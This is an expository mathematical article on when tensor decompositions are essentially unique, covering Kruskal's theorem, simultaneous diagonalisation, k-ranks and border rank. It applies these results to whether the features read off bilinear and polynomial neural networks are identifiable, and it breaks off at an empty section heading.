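# Unique tensor decompositions and canonical forms as a source of identifiable features in polynomial networks

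## Why factors are ambiguous, and what a polynomial network's function determines

A polynomial neural network computes outputs that are polynomials in its inputs. It only adds and multiplies, whereas most networks also apply a function such as a sigmoid to each hidden unit. Polynomials correspond to tensors, which are arrays of numbers with several indices, so the network's whole function can be written as a tensor and studied with algebra. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a trained network computes by studying its internal parts, hope to use this algebra to find features. Here, a feature is a direction, subspace or quadratic form proposed as a unit of the network's computation.

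Many settings of the weights give exactly the same function, so a feature read off one setting may be missing from another. A network is identifiable if its function determines its weights, apart from harmless changes such as renumbering the hidden units. *Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) treats this property as a key to interpretability.

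### Factoring a matrix

The ambiguity already appears with matrices. Suppose M = ABᵀ, where A and B have R columns each. For any invertible R × R matrix X,

M = ABᵀ = (AX)(BX⁻ᵀ)ᵀ,

because X and its inverse cancel in the middle (X⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse). Take the matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). If A is the identity and Bᵀ is M, then M is a sum of two terms, each a column times a row:

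M = (1, 0)ᵀ(2, 1) + (0, 1)ᵀ(1, 1).

Now let X have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The same formula gives

M = (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1).

Neither term of the second sum occurs in the first. Factor analysts, who want the columns of A to represent hidden causes of test scores, call this the rotation problem. Engineers can use the same ambiguity to compress the factors. A toy example in *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) rescales two factor matrices, which contain six distinct values between them, into a pair that contains only ones and twos. The new pair has the same product and takes less space to store.

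The usual way to choose one factorization is the singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ, in which U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is diagonal. Kolda and Bader's survey, *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, explains why this doesn't settle the choice of factors. One can choose A = UΣ and B = V, but A = UΣW and B = VW are equally valid for any orthogonal matrix W. The singular value decomposition is unique, when the singular values all differ, only because it requires orthogonality. For the matrix M above it gives a third answer, with terms along (0.85, 0.53) and (0.53, −0.85) and weights of about 2.62 and 0.38. Only the requirement that the vectors be perpendicular favours this answer over the other two. If two singular values are equal, even that requirement doesn't guarantee a unique answer. For example, twice the identity matrix splits equally well along any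 pair of perpendicular axes.

### Tensors and essential uniqueness

The order of a tensor is the number of its indices, and each index is a mode. A vector has order one and a matrix order two. A tensor of order three is a rank-one term if its entries have the form aᵢbⱼcₖ for three vectors a, b and c; the usual notation is a ⊗ b ⊗ c. A CP decomposition writes a tensor T as a sum of as few rank-one terms as possible,

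T = a₁ ⊗ b₁ ⊗ c₁ + … + a_R ⊗ b_R ⊗ c_R,

and the number R is the rank of T. The matrix whose columns are a₁ to a_R is a factor matrix, and there is one for each mode. The initials come from CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, the names that Carroll and Chang and, separately, Harshman gave the method in 1970, though Hitchcock had proposed the idea in 1927. "As few as possible" hides real difficulty. Finding the rank of a given tensor is NP-hard, and Kolda and Bader print a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor that needs three terms with real numbers and only two with complex ones.

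One can always reorder the terms of a decomposition, and scale the vectors within a term by factors α, β and γ as long as αβγ = 1. A decomposition is essentially unique if it allows no other changes. The factorization of a matrix of rank two or more is never essentially unique, because one can insert any invertible matrix X and its inverse between the factors without changing their product. The decomposition of a third-order tensor often is, and *On the Uniqueness of the Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of third-order tensors* (2013) stresses that it can be unique without added constraints such as orthogonality.

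The small example shows how a third-order tensor can rule out a rival decomposition that a matrix allows. If M is one slice of the tensor, we can build a second slice from the terms of the first sum with weights 1 and 3, which gives the rows (2, 1) and (3, 3). The rival terms, (1, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) and (1, 1)ᵀ(1, 1), are both symmetric matrices, so no weighting of them can produce this second slice, which is not symmetric. The X that worked for M alone therefore fails for the two slices together. Kruskal's condition, a count of linearly independent columns in the factor matrices, guarantees that every rival fails.

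### A bilinear layer as a tensor

The polynomial layer that interpretability researchers have studied most is the bilinear layer,

y = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)),

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Noam Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) presents it as a gated linear unit, a common component of language models, with the activation function left out. Deployed language models mostly keep the activation. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that anyone who wants a bilinear layer has to train a model from scratch. That seems too strong, since Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, report preliminary evidence that fine-tuning on little data can turn pretrained models such as TinyLlama-1.1B into bilinear ones.

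A neuron of the layer consists of one row of L, one row of R and one column of D. Write these as l_h, r_h and d_h for neuron number h. The neuron multiplies the two numbers l_h·x and r_h·x and adds the product to the output in the direction d_h. Summing over neurons, each output is

y_k = Σ_ij T_kij xᵢxⱼ, with T = Σ_h d_h ⊗ l_h ⊗ r_h.

*When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) points out that the stored weights already form a sum of rank-one terms, one for each neuron. No decomposition algorithm is needed to get it. The sum is a CP decomposition in the strict sense only if no shorter sum exists. For instance, the terms of two neurons with the same l and r would merge into one. Biases fit the same scheme if one appends a constant 1 to the input vector.

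However, the function does not determine T. For any direction u in the output space, the output along u is xᵀNx, where N = Σ_h (u·d_h) l_h r_hᵀ. Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part K, for which Kᵀ = −K. Because xᵀKx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, so xᵀKx = xᵀKᵀx = −xᵀKx, which means it is zero. The output along u therefore depends only on the symmetric part of N, Q = ½(N + Nᵀ). *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) calls Q an interaction matrix because its entries give how strongly each pair of inputs acts together.

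Suppose a neuron has l = (1, 0) and r = (0, 1), so it computes x₁x₂. Its matrix N has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). Swapping l and r changes the rows to (0, 0) and (1, 0), but Q is the same in both cases, with rows (0, ½) and (½, 0).

Averaging over the two input modes of T in this way gives the symmetrised tensor

S = ½ Σ_h d_h ⊗ (l_h ⊗ r_h + r_h ⊗ l_h).

The polarisation isomorphism is a classical one-to-one correspondence between symmetric tensors of order n and homogeneous polynomials of degree n (those in which every monomial has degree n). Two bilinear layers therefore compute the same function exactly when they have the same S, and any feature attributed to the layer's function must be computable from S alone.

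Symmetrising has a cost for the hope of reading features off the weights. A neuron supplies one rank-one term to T, but two to S unless l_h and r_h are parallel. One could look for a sum of squares instead, since

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

but the squares are arbitrary. Writing the same product as 2x₁ · ½x₂ gives the equally good ¼(2x₁ + ½x₂)² − ¼(2x₁ − ½x₂)². The natural unit for a bilinear layer is then the whole neuron, a vector d_h together with a matrix of rank two at most. Algebraists call such a unit a block term.

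### The freedoms of a stack of layers

In a stack of bilinear layers, the space between two consecutive layers is a bond, an index we sum over when multiplying the two layers' tensors. Every such stack has the following freedoms, whatever its weights.

| Freedom | Change to the weights | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Renumber the neurons | The same permutation of the columns of D and the rows of L and R | Inside a layer |
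| Rescale a neuron | l becomes αl, r becomes βr, d becomes d/(αβ) | Inside a layer |
| Swap a neuron's input vectors | l and r change places | Inside a layer |
| Change the basis of a bond | D becomes XD; the next layer's L and R become LX⁻¹ and RX⁻¹, for any invertible X | Between layers |

Other architectures have similar lists. In networks that square each hidden unit, Usevich and colleagues find that one can permute the units, or multiply the weights into a unit by α and the weights out of it by α⁻². In a gated layer that keeps its activation function, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) shows that one can still permute the hidden units, but can freely rescale only the branch without the activation. One also cannot swap the two branches, because only one of them has the activation. Zhao, Walters and Yu survey many more cases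 in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025). One can insert any invertible matrix and its inverse between two linear maps, but a function between them that acts on each coordinate separately usually allows only permutations, sometimes with changes of sign or scale.

Entrywise multiplication generally prevents the neurons of a bilinear layer from being mixed without changing the layer's function. Mixing the entries of Lx and of Rx with a matrix X and then multiplying entry by entry generally gives a different result from multiplying first and mixing afterwards. Lek-Heng Lim's *Tensors in computations* (2021) shows more generally that entrywise multiplication, unlike ordinary matrix multiplication, does not respect changes of basis. Because D, L and R share the neuron index, a change that cancels between two of them will usually leave them mismatched with the third.

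Some layers can have ambiguities beyond those in the table. Suppose two neurons feed the same output and compute x₁² and x₂². Their sum is also ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², so neurons that compute these two terms could replace them without changing the output. Usevich and colleagues give an example of a network with three inputs, two squared hidden units and two outputs. Its weights are unique, up to permutation and rescaling, if the output matrix is invertible and the two rows of the input matrix are linearly independent. The pair of neurons above violates the condition on the output matrix because both feed the same output. Depth adds another kind of ambiguity. A two-layer stack can compute x₁²x₂² either as the product of two squares or as the square of a product. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately, because symmetrising the tensor of the full stack would be too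 computationally demanding, but this does not reveal that the two stacks compute the same polynomial. Uniqueness theorems give conditions under which a network has none of these extra ambiguities.

No theorem of that sort can remove the freedom on the bonds, because X can be inserted whatever the weights are. This freedom is also much larger than the freedom to rescale neurons. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, trained a stack of three bilinear layers on photographs of house numbers, with an embedding that maps each image to 256 dimensions. An invertible matrix on a bond of that width has 65,536 free entries, while each neuron has two free scaling factors. They treat the stack as a tree of tensors in which each layer appears several times, so the same X has to act on every copy, but X is still arbitrary and has to be chosen by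 convention, as the singular value decomposition does for a matrix by requiring orthogonality. Such a convention is called a canonical form. Physicists have long used canonical forms for chains of tensors, where the freedom to insert X and X⁻¹ is called gauge freedom.

The network's inputs and outputs are different, because pixels and class labels have meanings of their own and there is no reason to mix them. A residual stream, the running sum to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, also narrows the choice of X, since all layers read from and write to one space and must share one X. If the transformer uses RMSNorm, which divides each vector by its root-mean-square size, X has to be a rotation or reflection, and *ARO* (2026) states that the same one must act on the embeddings, all the layers and the output head. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues argue that a residual stream can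 carry the meaningful basis of the input through every layer, which leaves no freedom in choosing X. This is right if the raw input enters the stream directly, but if a learned embedding comes first, the embedding can absorb the rotation.

### Two senses of "basis-independent"

An arbitrary change of basis X on a bond would do no harm if the features transformed with it. A method of finding features is covariant under a change of basis if applying the method in the new basis and translating the results back gives the same features. "Basis-independent" can mean covariant under every invertible change of basis, or it can mean the much weaker requirement of covariance under only rotations and reflections.

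CP decompositions are covariant under any invertible change of basis, which turns each rank-one term into another rank-one term and keeps the number of terms the same. Eigenvectors of interaction matrices, and singular vectors generally, are covariant only under rotations and reflections. Singular vectors need an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles), which, as *Tensors in computations* notes, limits the allowed changes of basis to those that preserve it. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that in trained networks, angles between directions in a hidden space depend on the parameterisation, so the usual Euclidean inner product has no special status there.

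A quadratic form in two variables illustrates this. With Q = diag(2, 1), the output is 2x₁² + x₂², and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is (1, 0), which corresponds to the feature x₁. Substituting x = Xx′, where X has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), gives the same function in new coordinates, 2x₁′² + 4x₁′x₂′ + 3x₂′². Its matrix XᵀQX has rows (2, 2) and (2, 3), and its largest eigenvalue is about 4.56, with an eigenvector proportional to (1, 1.28). The corresponding feature is the linear form x₁′ + 1.28x₂′, which becomes x₁ + 0.28x₂ in the original coordinates because x₁′ = x₁ − x₂ and x₂′ = x₂. The top feature has turned by about 16 degrees, although the function has not changed. Substituting x₁ = x₁′/√2 and x₂ = x₂′ instead turns Q into the identity matrix, for which every direction is an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so there is no top feature.

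This ambiguity affects the eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues extract from image classifiers in which a learned embedding precedes the bilinear layer. Any invertible X can be inserted at the bond between the two, along with its inverse, without changing what the classifier computes. The eigenvectors therefore depend on which X training arrived at as well as on the classifier's function. If the leading eigenvectors look alike from run to run, as the paper reports, that similarity must come from training.

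Suppose we add a second output, y₂ = x₁² + 3x₂², to the form above, y₁ = 2x₁² + x₂². Up to scale, x₁ and x₂ are then the only two linear forms whose squares combine to give both outputs. In the new coordinates, a CP decomposition finds x₁′ + x₂′ and x₂′, which are x₁ and x₂ in the original coordinates. With y₁ alone, infinitely many pairs of linear forms would work, and only a choice of inner product could single one out.

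## Kruskal's theorem: when a sum of rank-one terms is unique

Let u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), and build two matrices from them:

Q₁ = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1),

Q₂ = uuᵀ + 2vvᵀ, with rows (3, 2) and (2, 2).

Q₁ alone does not determine u and v, because it splits into two squares in infinitely many other ways, such as Q₁ = ½ppᵀ + ½qqᵀ with p = (2, 1) and q = (0, 1). But no combination of ppᵀ and qqᵀ equals Q₂, because the top-left entry of any such combination is twice the top-right one, and in Q₂ these entries are 3 and 2.

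With both matrices in hand, one can compute u and v. The product Q₂Q₁⁻¹ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 2). Its eigenvectors are u, with eigenvalue 1, and v, with eigenvalue 2. This works because Q₁ = UUᵀ and Q₂ = U diag(1, 2) Uᵀ, where U is the matrix with columns u and v, so that

Q₂Q₁⁻¹ = U diag(1, 2) Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹ = U diag(1, 2) U⁻¹.

Multiplying in the other order gives Q₁⁻¹Q₂, with rows (1, 0) and (1, 2). Its eigenvectors are (1, −1) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular to v and u, respectively. Q₁ maps them to u and v. The computation uses no lengths or angles, so its results are covariant under every invertible change of basis, unlike the eigenvectors of a single interaction matrix.

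### Simultaneous diagonalisation

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two slices of the third-order tensor u ⊗ u ⊗ (1, 1) + v ⊗ v ⊗ (1, 2). The same method works for any tensor T = a₁ ⊗ b₁ ⊗ c₁ + … + a_r ⊗ b_r ⊗ c_r whose factors are independent enough. Let A, B and C be its factor matrices, and suppose for simplicity that A and B are square and invertible.

1. Choose a random vector x and add up the slices of T along the third mode, using the entries of x as weights. The result is a matrix T_x = A D_x Bᵀ, where D_x is diagonal with entries x·c₁, …, x·c_r. Do the same with a second random vector y.
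2. Compute T_xT_y⁻¹ = A D_xD_y⁻¹ A⁻¹. Its eigenvectors are the columns of A, and its eigenvalues are the ratios (x·cᵢ)/(y·cᵢ).
3. Compute T_xᵀ(T_yᵀ)⁻¹ = B D_xD_y⁻¹ B⁻¹, whose eigenvectors are the columns of B. Because the eigenvalues are the same as before, they show which column of A belongs with which column of B.
4. Solve a system of linear equations for C.

If A and B have more rows than columns, the same steps work with a pseudo-inverse in place of the inverse, as long as A and B each have linearly independent columns. The vectors in C can be linearly dependent, provided no two are proportional, because the eigenvalues then differ for almost every choice of x and y.

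Mathematicians usually attribute this method to Jennrich, although *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition* (Rhodes, 2013) notes that people have rediscovered the underlying idea many times. The method is fast, with the number of arithmetic steps for an n₁ × n₂ × n₃ tensor growing in proportion to n₁n₂n₃ + r³, according to *An Algorithmic Proof of Kruskal's Tensor Decomposition Theorem* (Bhargava, Schulman and Sivan, 2026).

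It also proves uniqueness. Suppose T has another decomposition with at most r terms. Because T_y has rank r, this decomposition must have exactly r terms, with linearly independent vectors in each of the first two modes. Its first-mode vectors must then be eigenvectors of T_xT_y⁻¹, and if the eigenvalues all differ, each eigenvector is unique up to scale.

The method's weakness is that it requires linear independence in two modes, so the number of terms r cannot exceed the dimension of either mode. The tensor of a bilinear layer with more neurons than inputs does not meet this requirement, because neither the l vectors nor the r vectors can be linearly independent.

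### Counting independent columns

Joseph Kruskal found a weaker requirement in 1977, while working on statistical models from psychology. It uses the k-rank of a matrix, which is the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. This is stricter than ordinary rank, which requires only one linearly independent set of k columns.

The matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) has rank 3 but a k-rank of only 2, because the fourth column is the sum of the first two. Changing the fourth column to (1, 1, 1) raises the k-rank to 3, while changing it to (2, 0, 0) lowers the k-rank to 1, since two columns are then proportional. The rank stays 3 in both cases. Landsberg (2009) describes k-rank geometrically in *Kruskal's Theorem*, treating each column as a point in projective space, where scale does not matter. A k-rank of at least 2 means that no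 two points coincide, and a k-rank of at least 3 means that no three lie on a line either.

Kruskal's theorem concerns a tensor with a known decomposition into r terms, where r is at least 2. Write k_A, k_B and k_C for the k-ranks of the factor matrices. If

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2,

then the tensor has rank r and the decomposition is essentially unique.

In the example with u and v, each of the three factor matrices has k-rank 2, so Kruskal's condition holds with equality, as 2 + 2 + 2 = 2·2 + 2. Simultaneous diagonalisation also corresponds to equality, with k-ranks r, r and 2. The condition also covers the small network of Usevich and colleagues with two squared hidden units. Its tensor has one term per hidden unit, and their requirements on the weights make all three k-ranks equal to 2.

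Kruskal's condition guarantees that a decomposition is unique and that no sum with fewer terms exists. A decomposition that satisfies it therefore establishes the tensor's rank, which is hard to find in general.

If all three modes have dimension n, no k-rank can exceed n, so Kruskal's condition can hold for up to 3n/2 − 1 terms. For n = 10 that means 14 terms, compared with 10 for simultaneous diagonalisation. Many tensors with more terms also have unique decompositions, but proving it takes other methods.

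Sidiropoulos and Bro (2000), in *On the uniqueness of multilinear decomposition of N-way arrays*, extended the result to higher orders. For a tensor with d modes, the condition is

k₁ + k₂ + … + k_d ≥ 2r + d − 1.

Each extra mode adds its k-rank to the left side of the inequality but only 1 to the right. With modes of dimension 10, the largest number of terms the condition allows rises from 14 at order three to 18 at order four and 23 at order five. *A homogeneous geometry of low-rank tensors* (Jacobsson, 2025) singles out the easily checked corollary that a decomposition of order three or higher is essentially unique if the vectors in each mode are linearly independent.

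The third-order theorem also applies to a higher-order tensor if we merge several modes into one. Merging modes J and K gives a mode with k-rank at least min(k_J + k_K − 1, r). The actual k-rank is often larger, so merging can prove a decomposition unique when the direct count does not.

For almost all factor matrices, there is no need to compute k-ranks at all. A generic matrix with κ rows and r columns has the largest k-rank that its size allows, min(r, κ). *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses this fact for latent-class models, in which each person belongs to one of r hidden classes and the answers to three questions are independent within each class. The table of joint probabilities is a third-order tensor with one rank-one term per class. If the questions have κ₁, κ₂ and κ₃ possible answers, generic parameters are identifiable,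 up to renumbering the classes, whenever

min(r, κ₁) + min(r, κ₂) + min(r, κ₃) ≥ 2r + 2.

Three questions with five answers each can therefore separate up to six classes. This generic result assumes, however, that the entries of the factor matrices can vary freely, and a model's structure can prevent that.

### Why the count is enough

In the example with u and v, the only combinations of the slices with rank one, up to scale, are Q₂ − Q₁ = vvᵀ and 2Q₁ − Q₂ = uuᵀ. Every other nonzero combination has rank two. These ranks depend only on the tensor, so every decomposition of it must be consistent with them. Kruskal's proof extends this observation to tensors whose low-rank combinations need not have rank one.

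Suppose that T has a rival decomposition with r terms and factor matrices Ã, B̃ and C̃. Combine the slices with a vector of weights x, as in simultaneous diagonalisation. Let w be the number of original terms that survive, meaning those with x·cᵢ ≠ 0, and let w̃ be the number of rival terms that survive. The rank of the combined matrix T_x cannot exceed w̃, because T_x is a sum of w̃ matrices of rank one. A classical inequality due to Sylvester gives a bound from the other side:

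rank T_x ≥ min(k_A, w) + min(k_B, w) − w.

If x removes all but at most r − rank(C̃) + 1 of the rival terms, Kruskal's condition implies that w ≤ min(k_A, k_B). For example, if w were larger than both k_A and k_B, the two bounds on w̃ would together give w ≥ r + 1, which is impossible with only r terms. The right side of Sylvester's inequality therefore equals w, so w ≤ w̃, which means that x removes at least as many of the original terms as of the rival ones.

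By the permutation lemma, if w ≤ w̃ for every such x and no two columns of C are proportional, then C and C̃ have the same columns up to order and scale. Landsberg's proof treats the columns as points and x as a hyperplane containing the points whose terms x removes. Any hyperplane that contains enough points from C̃ then contains at least as many from C. By induction, the same holds for subspaces of lower dimension, down to single points, so every point from C̃ is also a point from C. Repeating the argument for A and B shows that the two decompositions use the same vectors in each mode, and a further step shows that they combine these vectors into the same terms.

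Kruskal's proof took 16 pages, which Landsberg cut to two. Rhodes gave a different proof that avoids the permutation lemma. He projects the tensor to remove chosen terms until simultaneous diagonalisation applies to the rest, then uses induction on the number of terms.

None of this gives an efficient way to find the decomposition. Bhargava and colleagues note that no algorithm faster than exponential time was known even for k-ranks of r, r − 1 and 3, which differ only slightly from the case that simultaneous diagonalisation covers. Their algorithm searches for the weightings x at which the combined slices have the lowest rank. Each term defines a hyperplane, and after a random projection these weightings are the points where several of the hyperplanes meet. The algorithm recovers the hyperplanes from these points and one factor matrix from the hyperplanes, then finds the other two matrices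 by simultaneous diagonalisation.

For r terms, the running time is n raised to a power proportional to k, where n is the sum of the three dimensions and k is 2r + 2 minus the largest sum of two k-ranks. If all k-ranks equal r, k is 2 and the algorithm runs in polynomial time. If every mode has dimension m and there are 3m/2 − 1 terms, the most that Kruskal's condition allows, k is m and the running time is exponential. Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the whole range.

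Bhargava and colleagues call their proof of the theorem the first algorithmic one. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border Rank=Rank for Kruskal Tensors and a Kruskal's Theorem for Skew Decompositions*, instead credit a 2014 paper by Domanov and De Lathauwer, and describe Bhargava and colleagues' proof as similar, with a thorough analysis of running time. Running time matters less to someone who starts from a network's weights, because the weights already provide a decomposition and only its uniqueness is in doubt.

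### Two terms that share a vector

Kruskal's condition always fails if two columns of a factor matrix are proportional, and in that case uniqueness fails as well. Take the tensor

T = e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ c + e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ c + e₃ ⊗ e₃ ⊗ c′,

where e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the coordinate vectors in three dimensions, c = (1, 1) and c′ = (1, 2). It describes a layer with two outputs, y₁ = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² and y₂ = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₃². The k-ranks are 3, 3 and 1, which add up to 7, and three terms need 8.

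Because the first two terms share c, we can combine them into (e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂) ⊗ c. The part in brackets is just a matrix of rank two, with all the ambiguity of matrix factorization. With f = e₁ + e₂ and g = e₁ − e₂, it also equals ½ f ⊗ f + ½ g ⊗ g, so

T = ½ f ⊗ f ⊗ c + ½ g ⊗ g ⊗ c + e₃ ⊗ e₃ ⊗ c′.

This is a different sum of three rank-one terms for the same tensor. There are infinitely many others, one for each way of factoring the matrix in brackets.

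Simultaneous diagonalisation recovers only part of the decomposition of T. The slices of T are diag(1, 1, 1) and diag(1, 1, 2). Multiplying the second by the inverse of the first gives diag(1, 1, 2), which has the eigenvector e₃ with eigenvalue 2. Every nonzero vector in the plane spanned by e₁ and e₂ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The method therefore finds e₃ and the plane, but cannot single out a pair of vectors in the plane.

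Rhodes proves this in general. If A and B have linearly independent columns and C has no zero column, we can group the terms whose c vectors are proportional. Every decomposition of the same length then has matching groups, and the vectors in matching groups span the same subspace in each mode.

The symmetrised tensor S of a bilinear layer has the same defect, because each neuron contributes two terms that share the output vector d_h. The k-rank of the output mode is therefore 1, even for generic weights. Kruskal's theorem may well apply to the unsymmetrised tensor, but the layer's function does not determine that tensor.

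If the input vectors of all the neurons are jointly linearly independent, and no two of the d_h are proportional, then Rhodes' result implies that S determines the plane containing l_h and r_h for each neuron, and determines d_h up to scale. This requires at least twice as many inputs as neurons, which few layers have.

### Where the condition is sharp, and where it is not

*On Uniqueness in CANDECOMP/PARAFAC* (ten Berge and Sidiropoulos, 2002) reviews a necessary condition for uniqueness beyond having no proportional columns: the matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ must be linearly independent, and likewise for the other two pairs of modes. If Σ nᵢaᵢbᵢᵀ = 0 with the nᵢ not all zero, adding the nᵢ to a row of C would leave the tensor unchanged. A unique decomposition therefore cannot have more terms than the product of any two dimensions.

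Even both conditions together do not guarantee uniqueness. A layer with two inputs and three squared hidden units can compute

y₁ = x₁², y₂ = x₂², y₃ = (x₁ + x₂)².

No two units have proportional input or output weights. The k-ranks are 2 for each input mode and 3 for the output mode, a total of 7, which is one short of the 8 that three terms need. Since

(x₁ + x₂)² = ½(x₁ + 2x₂)² + ½x₁² − x₂²,

a layer whose third unit computes (x₁ + 2x₂)² can produce the same three outputs after a change in the output weights. In fact, quadratic forms in two variables make up a space of only three dimensions, so any three squares that are linearly independent would do.

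For two or three terms, ten Berge and Sidiropoulos prove that the decomposition is never unique if Kruskal's condition fails. For more terms, the bound is still sharp in a weaker sense. Lovitz and Petrov (2021) explain in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* that, by a theorem of Harm Derksen, some decompositions whose k-ranks fall short of the bound by just one are not unique. Kruskal's theorem would therefore be false with a lower number on the right side of its inequality.

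This leaves open whether some decompositions that violate the condition are unique anyway. Kruskal conjectured in 1989 that his condition was generally necessary for two or more terms, and ten Berge and Sidiropoulos disproved this with an example of four terms. Up to simple rescaling, it has the following columns:

| Factor matrix | Columns | Rank | k-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | e₁, e₂, e₃, (1, 1, 0) | 3 | 2 |
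| B | e₁, e₂, e₃, (1, 0, 1) | 3 | 2 |
| C | the four coordinate vectors in four dimensions | 4 | 4 |

The k-ranks add up to 8, while Kruskal's theorem requires at least 10 for four terms, but the decomposition is still unique. Because C is the identity matrix, each slice of the tensor is one of the four matrices aᵢbᵢᵀ. Another decomposition would have to use other rank-one matrices from their span, and a short calculation with determinants shows that the only rank-one matrices there are multiples of these four.

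If we change the last column of B to (1, 1, 0), the same as the last column of A, all the ranks and k-ranks stay the same, but the decomposition is no longer unique. The first, second and fourth terms now repeat the example with three squared hidden units. So no test based only on the ranks and k-ranks of the factor matrices can be both necessary and sufficient.

Lovitz and Petrov's generalization instead places a condition on every subset of at least two terms. For a subset of s terms, the ordinary rank of its vectors in each mode, summed over the d modes, must be at least 2s + d − 1. If every subset meets this condition, the decomposition is essentially unique. Kruskal's theorem is a special case.

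The criterion also distinguishes the two tensors with four terms. In the one with a unique decomposition, the ranks for the full set of terms are 3, 3 and 4, which add up to exactly the required 10. The ranks for the first, second and fourth terms are 2, 3 and 3, which add up to exactly the required 8, and all the other subsets also meet the criterion. Changing the last column of B reduces the ranks for the first, second and fourth terms to 2, 2 and 3, which add up to only 7.

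The proof of the generalization uses what Lovitz and Petrov call a splitting theorem instead of the permutation lemma. If the vectors of a set of rank-one tensors span enough dimensions in each mode relative to the dimension of the tensors' own span, then the set splits into two groups whose spans have only zero in common. To prove uniqueness, one combines the terms of the original decomposition with the negated terms of a second decomposition of the same tensor, so that the total is zero. If this combined set splits, each group must also sum to zero, because otherwise a nonzero tensor would lie in both spans. One can keep splitting until each group contains just one term from each decomposition, and these two terms must then be equal.

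Checking either condition on a large network is hard. The number of subsets doubles with each additional term, so 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. According to Lovitz and Petrov, checking their condition takes essentially as much computation as checking Kruskal's, and deciding whether a matrix has a given k-rank is NP-hard. Some cases are easy, such as a matrix with linearly independent columns, whose k-rank is the number of columns. For wide layers, one will mostly have to rely on such cases or on the generic version of the theorem.

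### Limits of shorter sums

Kruskal's theorem rules out a shorter exact decomposition, but a shorter sum might still come arbitrarily close to the tensor. For two linearly independent vectors a and b, the tensor

a ⊗ a ⊗ b + a ⊗ b ⊗ a + b ⊗ a ⊗ a

has rank three. The difference

(1/ε)(a + εb) ⊗ (a + εb) ⊗ (a + εb) − (1/ε) a ⊗ a ⊗ a

has only two terms, and as ε shrinks it approaches the same tensor. The two terms grow without limit while almost cancelling each other. The border rank of a tensor is the smallest number of terms with which one can approximate it as closely as one likes, and here it is two. Someone who fitted two terms to this tensor would see the error fall towards zero and might conclude, wrongly, that two terms were enough.

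The example violates Kruskal's condition, since a appears twice in every mode. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz prove that the border rank equals the rank under Kruskal's condition, and even under the weaker condition k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 1, which lowers Kruskal's bound by one. Their result therefore covers the layer with three squared hidden units. That layer's decomposition is not unique, but no sequence of two-term sums converges to its tensor.

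Their proof returns to the combinations of slices that have low rank. For m = r − k_C, the weightings x for which the combined slices T_x have rank at most m form a union of subspaces of dimension n₃ − r + m, where n₃ is the dimension of the third mode. Each subspace consists of the weightings that remove a particular set of r − m terms. For a tensor with only s terms, the corresponding set has dimension at least n₃ − s + m, which is larger if s < r. This dimension can increase in a limit of tensors but cannot decrease. A limit of shorter sums therefore cannot equal T, because its set of weightings would have a larger dimension than T's.

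The same approach leads to a definition of Kruskal's condition in terms of the tensor itself rather than a decomposition. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz use this definition to show that the rank-r tensors satisfying the condition form an open set among all rank-r tensors. If such a tensor changes by a small enough amount and keeps its rank, its decomposition therefore remains unique. Robust versions of Kruskal's theorem address how far the factors move under such a change.

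## Uniqueness with more terms than dimensions

Hidden layers are usually wider than their inputs, often four times as wide in transformers. Many interpretability researchers also think that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, along directions that overlap slightly. In both cases, the corresponding sum of rank-one terms is overcomplete, meaning it has more terms than its vectors have dimensions.

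A bilinear layer with n = 512 inputs, 512 outputs and 4n = 2,048 neurons has a tensor T that is a sum of 2,048 rank-one terms. Simultaneous diagonalisation handles up to 512 terms and Kruskal's condition up to 767, so neither covers this layer.

Statisticians also work with models that have more terms than dimensions. Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013), in *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, give the example of a popular speech recognition toolkit that describes sound with 39 numbers, while its models have many more hidden states. They address this by using higher-order tensors. With 2,048 terms in 512 dimensions, a ninth-order tensor can satisfy the higher-order version of Kruskal's condition, because nine k-ranks of 512 add up to 4,608 and the condition requires at least 4,104. A statistician can get such a tensor by estimating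 higher moments of the data. A bilinear layer's tensor has order three however much data is available, because the layer computes quadratic polynomials.

### Counting parameters

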